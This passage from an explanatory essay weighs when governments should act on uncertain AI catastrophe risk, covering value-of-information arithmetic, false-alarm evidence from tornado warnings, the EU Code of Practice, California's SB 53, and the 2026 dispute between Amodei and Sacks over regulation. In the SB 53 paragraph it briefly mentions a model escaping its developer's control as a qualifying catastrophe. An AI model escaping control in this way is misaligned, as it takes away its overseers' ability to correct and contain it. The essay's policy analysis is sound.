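The answer also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were a hundred times as large, the pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.0125%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is enough reason to believe in God.

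Better information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A study that could distinguish 0.1% from 0.38% would be useless here, because testing is the best choice in both cases. But suppose the government thinks that 0.38% and 3% are equally likely. If it has to choose now, the pause is slightly better than testing, with an average net benefit of $70 billion. If a study could first show which probability is right, the government would choose testing at 0.38% and the pause at 3%, and the average would rise to $147 billion. It should be willing to pay up to $76 billion for that study if waiting does no harm. If the measures become less effective in the meantime, the advantage of waiting shrinks, and it disappears once the delay has removed about 31% of the protection.

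This assumes that some study could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much evidence about extinction by AI can be found, and if they are right, there is little to gain from waiting either. Testing also produces evidence, a benefit the table leaves out.

A false alarm can also cause harms beyond those of the measure itself. El Louadi argues that fear of extinction diverts money and attention from job losses, bias and the concentration of power, and lets the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety.

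### Crying wolf

False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. Some false alarms are unavoidable, because sensible precautions usually turn out to have been unnecessary. In the example, a government that introduces testing when the probability is 0.05% has made a reasonable choice, but 1,999 times out of 2,000 no catastrophe would have happened even without the testing.

Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms damage trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it raised many false alarms, but also if they thought it missed many tornadoes, so failing to warn can damage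 trust too. But people soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, so the effect may differ for AI warnings that cover decades.

Some of the cases that critics often cite as false alarms by AI researchers were precautions rather than failed predictions. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, for instance to write fake news, but it had not predicted a catastrophe.

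The failed extinction forecasts are a clearer warning. Critics cited them as evidence against the species-area formula, even though most of the forecasters hadn't used it. Similarly, if a few prominent people predict an AI disaster by a certain year and it doesn't happen, more careful researchers may lose credibility too.

### What the rules require

Existing rules make companies assess catastrophic risks, but they don't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before a company must act. The European Union's Code of Practice commits developers who sign it to estimating and modelling the risks of their most advanced models. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code's Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that can't be compared.

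California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law specifies how severe the incident must be but not how likely, so "material" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

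In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, insisting that AI regulation be based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

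Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants stronger rules and complained in June that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic published a framework that would make independent testing mandatory and let the government block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) whose developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

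In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, recounts that David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach, told Amodei to "go ahead" without waiting for anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues doubt that the market will produce enough safety.

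A month later Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the leading companies, but objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above the same threshold, while California's is ten times as high. Sacks has a point, because more companies will pass any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. His objection is weaker against the June framework, which would have exempted most startups because of their size.

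In November Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", and in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues for lighter rules and points out that anything stricter would have to survive a presidential veto.

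The charge of regulatory capture is plausible, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a small competitor. But Anthropic's interests don't determine whether testing is worth its cost, just as the company ties of Bommasani's colleagues didn't determine whether their argument was right.

The parts of the plan also need different amounts of evidence. Risk assessments and tests cost little compared with the losses they might prevent. A wait of two or three months costs more, and blocking a training run could cost billions. Even without proof that any current model is dangerous, Congress could grant the power to block a run, as long as officials could use it only when a test gave them good reason. The law would then have to define a good reason and limit what officials could do without one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* itself warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed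 regulatory power".
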